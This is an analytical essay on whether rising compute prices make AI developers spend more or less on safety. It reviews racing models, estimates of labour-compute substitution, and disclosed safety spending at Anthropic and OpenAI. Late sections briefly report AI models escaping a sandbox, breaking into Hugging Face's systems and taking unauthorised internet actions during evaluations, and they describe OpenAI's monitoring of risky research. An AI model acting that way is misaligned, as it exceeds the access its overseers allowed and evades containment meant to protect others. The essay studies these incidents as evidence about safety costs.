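In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers choose once and never see what their rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's profits but adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If its rival stays where it is, a firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the disaster risk it takes on in the same period.

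Each firm wants to continue when risk is low, whatever the other does, but when risk is high it would prefer to stop if the other stops too. Firms that see each other's decisions immediately can both stop, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and do the same. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may race until a disaster happens. The same can happen if each firm doubts that the other is rational. Faster detection does not always help, because it also means that a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

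The price of compute does not appear in their model, since advancing costs nothing. Adding a cost is straightforward. With its rival standing still, a firm would continue only if

profit growth > disaster risk + (cost of advancing / value of all future profits)

with everything measured over the same period. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent over a year of further development, the disaster risk is 15 percent, and the compute costs 3 percent of what the firm's future profits are worth. The firm continues. If the price of compute doubles, the right-hand side rises to 21 percent and the firm stops. A compute price can therefore tip the balance for firms that are already close to stopping, but it does very little when the expected profits are huge compared with the compute bill.

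In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can speed up, slow down and restart. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of it. The paper compares two possible equilibria, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research). Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect each other to do.

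Suppose the disaster risk is constant, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a firm at top speed. Pacing then becomes possible at a risk of 0.5, and racing becomes impossible above 1.0. If more expensive compute cut the firms' top speed by 20 percent while safety research continued at the same speed, these boundaries would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so the firms could pace themselves at risks that were previously too low to allow it. If safety research also slowed by 20 percent, the boundaries would fall only to 0.4 and 0.8. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because the longer a firm can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

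*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to measure how strong the pressure to race is. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. In the baseline scenario, the companies use 50 percent for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent probability.

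Competing companies depart from the common rule for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the risk it creates, and each improves its chance at the commercial prize by arriving first. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, which is about 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, or about 2 percentage points of probability at that level. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that companies would settle on 50 percent. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, the contest explains less than half of the gap between the companies and the common rule on average.

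In the model, safety measures lose some of their effect when companies can respond by racing faster. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, leaving less for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. A company that slowed down alone would achieve only about a quarter of what the common rule would, because its rivals would slow down only partway.

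Gan and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies a similar model to rival countries, both take the amount of compute as given. But the equations show what would happen if higher prices left every company with half as much compute. As in Gan's other model, capability research depends on the amount of compute it gets, and safety research only on its share. If the shares stayed the same, development would take 22 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent. But the companies would instead raise capability research to its maximum share of 95 percent and leave nothing for customers, so research compute would fall by only 5 percent and the benefit would almost disappear. Real companies could not do this because they need revenue from customers, which the model leaves out. A milder version is plausible, in which most of the shortage falls on customers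 and research continues.

The effect of compute prices on safety may also depend on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). Whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. If higher compute prices have the same effect as giving each firm fewer resources, a price rise could make an industry with few firms safer but a more crowded one more dangerous.

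### Fixed prizes, no exit and a single input

Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize is worth the same however capable the winning system is. This is why a heavily subsidised developer eventually turns to safety, because once it is sure to win, it gains nothing from more performance. They concede that their claim about large subsidies would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake. A real leader earns more by making its system better, so it would presumably keep improving it. A prize that depends on performance would also shrink when compute becomes more expensive, which would weaken the incentive to race but leave developers with less to lose from a disaster.

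The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, and allowing this can reverse the result. Suppose that, in the example with θ = 0, developers decide whether to take part before they buy any compute. One that stays out creates no risk, but it still suffers if the other causes a disaster. At a price of 0.3, both are better off taking part, and the chance of no disaster is 71 percent. At a price of 0.6, each would do better to stay out if the other took part. If both had to take part, as the model assumes, the chance of no disaster would fall to 64 percent. If one left, it would rise to 83 percent, because the other would no longer need to compete. Higher compute prices may therefore do more for safety by reducing the number of competitors than by changing how each of them behaves, and lower prices could draw new competitors in.

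The third simplification, which can be relaxed, is that compute is the only input, although safety work and performance work also need people. In the two conditions for a best response, how much a developer *spends* on safety and on performance depends only on the outcome, not on prices. For a given outcome, the developer therefore behaves as if σ were 1, buying one percent less of either kind of work when its price rises by one percent. This follows from how the model describes production and the contest, and Jensen and colleagues did not measure it.

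Now give safety work and performance work the compute intensities κ_s and κ_p from the previous section. X_s and X_p then stand for amounts of work instead of compute. A one percent rise in the price of compute makes developers do κ_s percent less safety work and κ_p percent less performance work, before they react to the new level of risk. The direct effect on their odds of safety is

θ × β × κ_p − α × κ_s percent

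In the examples above, the developers' reaction makes this effect smaller but does not change its sign. Dearer compute therefore improves safety if

θ > (α/β) × (κ_s/κ_p)

This condition is the same as the original one if both kinds of work use only compute. If safety work uses only staff, the boundary drops to zero, and a higher compute price helps whenever stronger systems are even slightly harder to make safe. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.3 for κ_s and 0.7 for κ_p, and α equal to β, θ has to be above 0.43 instead of 1 for a higher price to help. If AI agents did half of the safety staff's work and κ_s rose to 0.65, the boundary would rise to 0.93.

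## How easily do AI companies substitute people for compute?

The earlier examples used invented values of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to use data on AI companies to estimate how easily a company can replace research compute with staff, meaning all its employees. Here σ is again the elasticity between compute and people, not between safety and performance. The study has no separate figures for safety teams and does not measure how easily safety inputs replace compute.

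The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute matters to the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off rapidly accelerating progress without more chips. This is plausible if extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a lack of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's remark that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". The main estimate used in the debate came from manufacturing plants and was for labour and capital in general.

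### Four companies, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute, K, and staff, H, for whatever amount of research it wants to do. With a CES function, this gives the earlier formula for the input ratio, here in logarithms:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

w is the average cost of an employee, and r is the price of a unit of compute. σ is 2 if compute per employee rises by 2 percent whenever wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate reflects changes within companies over time rather than lasting differences between them.

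The data run through 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These periods add up to 25 company-years, although the results table lists 27.

| Quantity | Source | What Whitfill and Wu had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook | Researchers are a constant share of employees |
| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is 40 percent of total pay |
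| Compute price | Epoch AI's data on chip rental rates, converted into computing operations per dollar | Which chips each company used in each year |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | In years without a major model, the same as the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The same ratio for every company and year |

The one-third figure comes from a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable.

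### Two answers from the same spending

With research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When they simulated errors in the data to reflect their uncertainty about it, the standard error rose to 0.66. Even then, the 95 percent range is about 1.3 to 3.9, so staff and compute look like good substitutes.

But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If researchers therefore need experiments close to the size of the company's largest model, a given amount of research compute buys fewer useful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model uses the number of such experiments as the input, which they take to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The equation then has another term:

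ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + a constant

This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the simulated errors. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company needs experiments and staff in fixed proportions.

A hypothetical example with round numbers shows how the same spending can support such different conclusions. Over several years, wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its initial level, and a company's staff grows fourfold. Its research compute and its largest training run both grow 64-fold.

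Suppose an AI company quadruples its staff and uses 64 times as much compute, while wages stay the same and the price of compute falls to a quarter of its earlier level. Compute per employee rises 16-fold, and wages rise fourfold relative to the price of compute. Since 16 is 4 squared, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2. However, suppose an experiment the size of the largest training run also needs 64 times as much compute, so it costs 16 times as much. The company then runs the same number of these experiments with four times the staff. Experiments per employee fall by a factor of four when their relative price rises 16-fold, so σ is 0.5 when measured with experiments instead of compute.

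In both calculations, spending on research compute has risen fourfold relative to spending on staff. If the company is buying computing operations, which became cheaper, the increase suggests that it substituted compute for staff. If it is buying frontier-size experiments, which became more expensive, the increase suggests that it had no good alternative.

### The effect of a fixed ratio

Setting research compute at one third of training compute is a particular problem for the experiments model. The number of frontier-size experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, so it never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu admit this in a footnote and say the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio changed a lot.

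Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. The outcome is research compute per employee, with research compute calculated as one-third of training compute. Because the regression controls for training compute, it can only explain differences in staff numbers. The estimate of −0.10 therefore contains no independent information about research compute. It means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had 0.1 percent more staff when wages were 1 percent higher relative to the price of compute.

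Controlling for training compute can push the estimate towards zero even if the compute model is correct and σ is well above one. Suppose a company buys extra compute for a reason unrelated to prices, such as a new investor. Both research compute per employee and training compute jump, and the regression attributes the first jump to the second. Because training compute also grew as chips became cheaper, the regression then attributes part of the real effect of prices to training compute too. Since staff numbers grew over the same years, the estimate can even fall slightly below zero. The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation in compute use was unrelated to prices.

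It also weakens Whitfill and Wu's main argument for the experiments model. They point out that if the compute model were right, adding training compute as a control should not change the estimate of σ. This would be a fair test if they had measured research compute separately. But the control is a multiple of part of the dependent variable, so the estimate could change even if the compute model were right.

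The ratio also matters for the compute model. If research compute in the round-number example had grown three times as much as training compute, the two values of σ would be 2.8 and 0.1 instead of 2 and 0.5. If it had grown only a third as much, they would be 1.2 and 0.9, which nearly agree.

The level of the ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for OpenAI puts research at about nine times the compute of final training runs, not a third. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of research and training. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Whitfill and Wu first posted their results, calculated that their method implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI, which actually spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error does not affect σ as long as it is unrelated to relative prices, since a constant multiple only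 changes the constant in the equation. That is correct for the compute model, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the multiple was constant.

### Trends, pay and staff numbers

Over the decade, compute became cheaper and companies used much more of it per employee. The regressions do not control for the year, so the estimates of σ include this growth as a response to prices even if it had other causes. Researchers also learned how capable larger models could be, which would have led companies to use more compute per employee even if prices had not changed. In the round-number example, if compute had also become four times as important relative to staff in the CES function, σ would be 1 instead of 2.

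Prices may also respond to the companies' decisions. A company that expands quickly can drive up researchers' pay, and Whitfill and Wu add that a general rise in researchers' productivity could raise both their pay and the compute each uses. To address this, they used only the part of the wage-to-compute price ratio that local wages for skilled workers predict. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 for the compute model and 0.13 for the experiments model. But local wages also tend to rise over time, so this does not remove the problem of shared trends. Local wages are also a slightly weak predictor in the experiments model, with an F-statistic of 9.88, just below the usual threshold of 10.

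The headcounts include product and operations staff. If those staff grew faster than research staff once the companies had products to sell, compute per researcher rose by more than compute per employee. If research staff only doubled in the round-number example while total staff grew fourfold, the compute model would give a σ of 2.5 and the experiments model 0.25. Counting research staff separately could therefore widen the gap between the two estimates.

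Another forum reader doubted that the companies were choosing the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, Anthropic should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but the reader put the actual ratio at 0.28. Whitfill and Wu replied with OpenAI's 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a ratio of 0.7, which is closer to 2.5 but still well below it. They agreed that bulk discounts on chips and the cost of absorbing many new employees at once could bias their estimate, because a company's real costs would differ from the prices in the data.

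The compute model's results vary more across the alternative versions than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call them all "qualitatively similar". With data from 2020 onwards only, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is statistically indistinguishable from one. In another version, σ falls below one, to 0.89.

The figure of 0.89 also appears in their reply to a third objection on the forum. A reader argued that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, because researchers can test the same idea with less compute. Whitfill and Wu accepted this and assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. However, the equation in their reply adjusts only the price of compute. If each chip does more useful work, the company also uses more effective compute per employee, so the equation should adjust that quantity too. If all these quantities grew at steady rates, making both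 adjustments would give a σ of about 1.5. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for easy substitution less than an estimate of 0.89 would.

### What the estimates would mean for safety staff

These numbers apply to safety only if companies substitute safety staff for compute exactly as they do other staff, so that the number of safety staff changes by the same percentage as total staff. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of research spending. The table uses their central value of 67 percent to show how a 20 percent rise in the compute price would change the number of safety staff if their pay stayed the same.

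| Estimate | σ | Fixed output | Fixed budget | Adjustable scale (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments model | 0 (for −0.10) | 0 | −12% | −22% |
| Compute model, price adjusted for algorithms | 0.89 | +12% | −1% | −13% |
| Compute model, from 2020 | 1.49 | +20% | +6% | −6% |
| Compute model, all years | 2.58 | +35% | +20% | +7% |

On a fixed budget, a developer would cut its safety staff by about an eighth under one of the two main estimates and increase it by a fifth under the other. The first row also assumes that the developer's largest model stays the same size. If the developer made its largest training run a sixth smaller, a frontier-size experiment would cost the same as before, and it would have no reason to change the size of its research staff.

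Safety staff may well differ from other staff in how easily they substitute for compute. People who study how a finished model behaves probably need fewer frontier-size experiments than people who design the next model, so a shortage of them would hold back their work less. Testers of new models may even be complements to compute, as in the earlier three-input example. The estimates also leave out the compute used to serve customers, so they don't cover monitoring.

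### What later work uses instead

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings "inconclusive". They cite the quality of the data and consider it unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, which is where the two models differ.

Researchers who need a value for the elasticity have mostly taken it from other work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of how AI automates the economy, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. The agreement among these values is weak evidence about AI companies because they draw on estimates of substitution between capital and labour in the wider economy. Ho and Whitfill use the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is one, as a baseline.

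In Tadepalli's simulations, σ accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-accelerating. It could still matter for safety budgets, because the model assumes that σ is below one, and a developer with a fixed budget responds to compute prices in opposite directions depending on whether σ is above or below one. The model also covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used in experiments.

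That distinction matters more now than it did in the years Whitfill and Wu studied. They assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. When AI systems do some of the research, a higher compute price also makes part of a company's labour more expensive, as it does with automated safety work. An estimate based on data from 2014 to 2024 would not capture this, even if the data were perfect.

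### How companies could measure it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If the algorithms usually do, companies have less need for frontier-size experiments, and the compute model becomes more plausible. But a test at the largest scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

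Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both labour and compute across teams inside a company. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents as cheaper labour, although the results might not carry over to people. Their cheapest option is to ask managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

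Under a CES function, managers' answers indicate whether σ is above or below one. If σ is one, the speed-up from doubling researchers multiplied by the speed-up from doubling compute equals the speed-up from doubling both. If the product is smaller, σ is below one, and if it is larger, σ is above one. But managers would have to judge very precisely. Suppose that both inputs are equally important and that doubling both doubles progress. Doubling researchers alone would then multiply progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better, since the answers would be 1.8 and 4.3, but few managers have experienced such a change.

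*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track their number of researchers, how they divide up their compute, and capital's share of research spending. Governments could collect the compute and capital figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Company-level records would replace the assumed one third and count researchers separately from other employees, but they would not show whether companies were responding to prices or to new technology.

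These measurements would give a σ for safety work only if companies carried them out on safety teams. Comparing those teams' progress is hard because, as Chan and colleagues note, safety is harder to measure than capabilities. A company could instead give safety teams budgets to spend on either chips or people, charge them randomly varied internal prices for chips, and record what they buy. Whitfill and Wu's first equation would then give σ for safety teams without anyone having to measure safety.

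## What is known about the cost of safety and developers' spending on it?

No leading AI developer publishes a safety budget that covers both staff and compute. The most direct evidence of spending on safety is a figure for a single week at Anthropic.

### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate their compute, and gave the company's own numbers as an example. From 13 to 20 July, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development. The company expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

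The figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety research. If another 5 percent of research compute went to work that makes models both safer and more useful, the safety share could be 6 or 11 percent, depending on whether that work counted. 박 (2026) explains in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary, that for an outside check, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions along with the figure, and someone would have to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work.

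The compute share also leaves out work that needs few chips, as Anthropic itself cautioned. Someone who spends a month working out how a model could cheat on a test may use almost no compute. Westover and Sheffield think it matters little how a definition treats activities that use very little compute, which is sensible for a rule meant to slow AI progress but would be a mistake in a safety budget.

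Summaries of the release differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led research, and 박 as safety's share *within* AI-led research. The second reading is probably right, since 박 describes the release in much more detail. If so, safety's share of AI-led research is twice its share of Anthropic's research overall, so a unit of safety compute is twice as likely as the average unit to go to AI-led work. That would fit the earlier suggestion that automation is making safety work more compute-intensive.

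Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, so a 6 percent share for safety research would have been about $250 million, or 2.5 percent of all the company's expenses. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the same 6 percent share, safety research would have used about $360 million of compute in that quarter if research still took 60 percent of compute, as in 2025, or about $240 million if customer demand had reduced research's share to 40 percent. Either way, Anthropic could have spent about as much on safety compute in that quarter as in all of 2025 without raising safety's share of research compute.

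These sums also help to estimate κ_s, the share of the cost of safety work that goes to compute. If κ_s were as low as 0.3, Anthropic would have spent about $575 million in 2025 on safety staff and other non-compute costs, a fifth of the $2.9 billion it spent on everything except compute. If κ_s were 0.65, it would have spent about $130 million, or less than 5 percent. A fifth is possible for a company that takes safety seriously, but much more than that seems unlikely, so κ_s is probably not far below 0.3. This estimate is rough because it applies a share from one week in 2026 to spending in 2025.

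The Chinese developers' accounts don't separate safety from other work either, but they do separate staff from compute. In the parts of 2025 that Epoch AI covers, Minimax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million. Compute made up 75 percent of this spending at Minimax and 72 percent at Z.ai, close to the 0.7 assumed for κ_p in the earlier examples. Some of those employees don't do research, so compute's share of spending on performance research is probably higher.

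### OpenAI's monitoring bill

OpenAI has disclosed that the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest research adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the figure is a share of the inference compute being monitored and varies considerably between runs. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

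This 20 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add only 5 percent to the company's total. That 5 percent would not include OpenAI's other safety research.

Some of the cost of safety never appears as a safety expense. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It ran smaller training jobs and evaluations in the meantime, so the chips were not necessarily idle, and the main cost was delay. In Gan's model, whether it is cheaper to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers would gain if the new systems were finished sooner. The cost of using the same number of chips for safety can therefore vary greatly, depending on what they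 would otherwise have been used for.

### The pledge of 2023

OpenAI had made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. It said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The promise covered a fifth of a fixed stock of compute, not of all OpenAI's future compute, and that stock has since grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the earlier stock is about 20,000 chips, or just over 1 percent of the later one. The promise may also have included compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, in which case it was larger.

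OpenAI does not seem to have kept even the narrower promise. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Rental prices for chips were falling at the time, but lower prices did not give the team a claim on chips that other teams also wanted.

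### What compute has cost since 2023

Rental prices fell steeply and then rose again. Eugene Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, reported that the price of renting an H100 fell from about $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage to about $2 in late 2024. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI paid a similar price in 2025. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, while its stock of compute grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That works out to between $1.70 and $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, depending on how quickly the stock grew.

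The market tightened in 2026, and hourly prices had risen by about 30 percent by May. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an xAI data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one. Counting only the first site's chips, that is $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent, so the true price is lower. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium over the usual rate.

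Newer chips do more computation per hour, so the price of a chip-hour is not the same as the price of compute. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which makes the same amount of computation about 23 percent cheaper. Over three years, that would cut the price by more than half. A 30 percent rise in rents cancels one year of this improvement almost exactly. By this measure, compute became much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, and the rise in early 2026 roughly halted the decline for a year. A developer still renting the same chips has seen its price of compute rise, but one that moved to newer chips may have seen little change.

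### Did safety budgets move with the price?

Nobody has published a study that links compute prices to developers' safety spending, and little of the data needed for one exists. The closest thing to a time series of safety spending is a count of publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share of publications about safety fell strongly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

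The three shares did not move together from 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence against a price effect, because developers with different budgets and customers can respond differently to cheaper compute. The shares are also weak evidence about spending. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, and a short post counts as much as a project that took a year. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company started to write more about its products.

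In 2026, compute became more expensive and OpenAI spent more on safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the shift of resources to a model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards: that incident, in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. Neither reason involves the price of chips, so the simultaneous rise in compute prices and safety spending does not show that one caused the other.

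Revenue growth is an even bigger problem for such a comparison. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Even if the whole 30 percent rise in rents fell between those two quarters and applied to every contract, Anthropic would still have bought 54 percent more compute. OpenAI faced the same market, but 刘 cites reports that its revenue rose by only 18 percent between the same two quarters while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Any difference between the two companies' safety budgets could come from their finances rather than the price of compute.

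Developers' spending also affects the price of compute. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the price rise, because they are buying so much. A developer that expands all its work at once, including safety research, helps drive up the price. A researcher who then regressed safety spending on the price would find a positive relationship, even if a higher price on its own led developers to spend less on safety.

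Better AI systems change how much compute a developer wants at a given price. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI tools double the effective amount of labour, an extra unit of compute becomes 46 percent more productive. A developer that values progress as much as before would then buy about 24 percent more compute even if its price rose by 30 percent. Safety teams that use AI agents have the same reason to ask for more chips.

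Rules and contracts also make it harder to measure how compute prices affect safety spending. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which may lead them to spend more on safety whatever compute costs. What a developer pays for compute in any one quarter is also an average over contracts it signed in different years. If two developers' contracts expire at different times, a rise in the market price reaches them at different times, for reasons unrelated to their views on safety. Researchers could learn much more by comparing the two developers' safety spending before and after each expiry than by comparing yearly totals, but they would need confidential data from both companies. The comparison would be less reliable for developers that can resell their contracted compute, because a higher market price affects them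 immediately.

### A cost that varies with capability

In the contest model by Jensen and colleagues, the effect of compute prices on safety depends on θ, which measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. Nobody has measured θ, but developers could report a closely related quantity, the amount of safety compute needed to keep risk constant as systems improve.

If a developer uses one percent more compute for performance, performance rises by β percent and safety falls by θβ percent. To restore the old level of safety, it needs θβ/α percent more safety compute. The required ratio of safety compute to performance compute therefore changes by

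(θβ/α − 1) percent

The ratio stays the same if θ equals α/β, the boundary above which more expensive compute makes identical developers safer. The effect of the price therefore depends on whether safety takes up a growing *share* of compute. If spending on safety grows only in proportion to everything else, the developer is at the boundary.

θ need not be the same at every level of capability. A weak system may need almost no safety work, while a system that can break into computer networks needs containment and monitoring that earlier systems did not. Later systems may be able to do much of the safety work themselves, or people may find safety methods that keep working however capable systems become. In either case, the required share would rise to a peak and then fall.

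The table gives a hypothetical example with α equal to β. In each row, the developer uses ten times as much performance compute as before and wants to stay equally safe.

| What happens as the system improves | Safety compute per 100 units of performance compute, before | After | Implied θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new danger appears | 6 | 20 | 1.52 |
| Known safeguards grow in step with the system | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
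| The system takes over much of the safety work | 20 | 5 | 0.40 |

A higher compute price would improve safety in the first row but worsen it in the last, because there it would keep developers longer at the stage when safety is expensive. A tax that helped in one period could therefore do harm in the next, even if the developers' other circumstances stayed the same.

The cost of safety can fall over time because researchers find a cheaper way to protect the same model, which is an increase in A, the productivity of safety work. θ describes how the cost changes when the model gets stronger and the methods stay the same. Real data usually mix the two effects, because developers change their models and methods together, so a fall in cost over time does not show that θ is low.

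### The early scaling results

The latest scaling results available to Jensen and colleagues were from 2021 and 2022, and they were mixed. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked language models questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Without further safety training, the largest, most capable models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned to imitate human errors better.

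Safety training seemed to work better on larger models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that such training made small models worse at other tasks but slightly improved large ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had people try to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback were harder to attack the larger they were, while the other types showed no clear trend with size.

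These results are not direct estimates of θ. Training a model with 52 billion parameters on a given set of examples takes about four times as much compute as training one with 13 billion, so the larger model received more safety compute, which may explain part of its advantage. These models also could not do much damage, and an experiment on rude or false answers is weak evidence about systems that can act on their own for hours.

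### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems have created dangers that require additional safeguards. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of Sol or above have access to tools. According to 刘, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in its own testing the month before. Weaker models could not have caused these incidents, so the incidents are good evidence that θ is above zero.

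It is less clear that θ is above α/β. When OpenAI introduced its new monitoring, the safety share of the affected work jumped, which seems to match the first row of the table. But OpenAI may have been spending too little before, in which case part of the increase pays for safety that its older models already needed, and the jump overstates how quickly the requirement grows. OpenAI's critics have also suggested that the pause might have had another cause, since a company could cite safety to explain a training run that went badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause is due to safety or to a bad training run.

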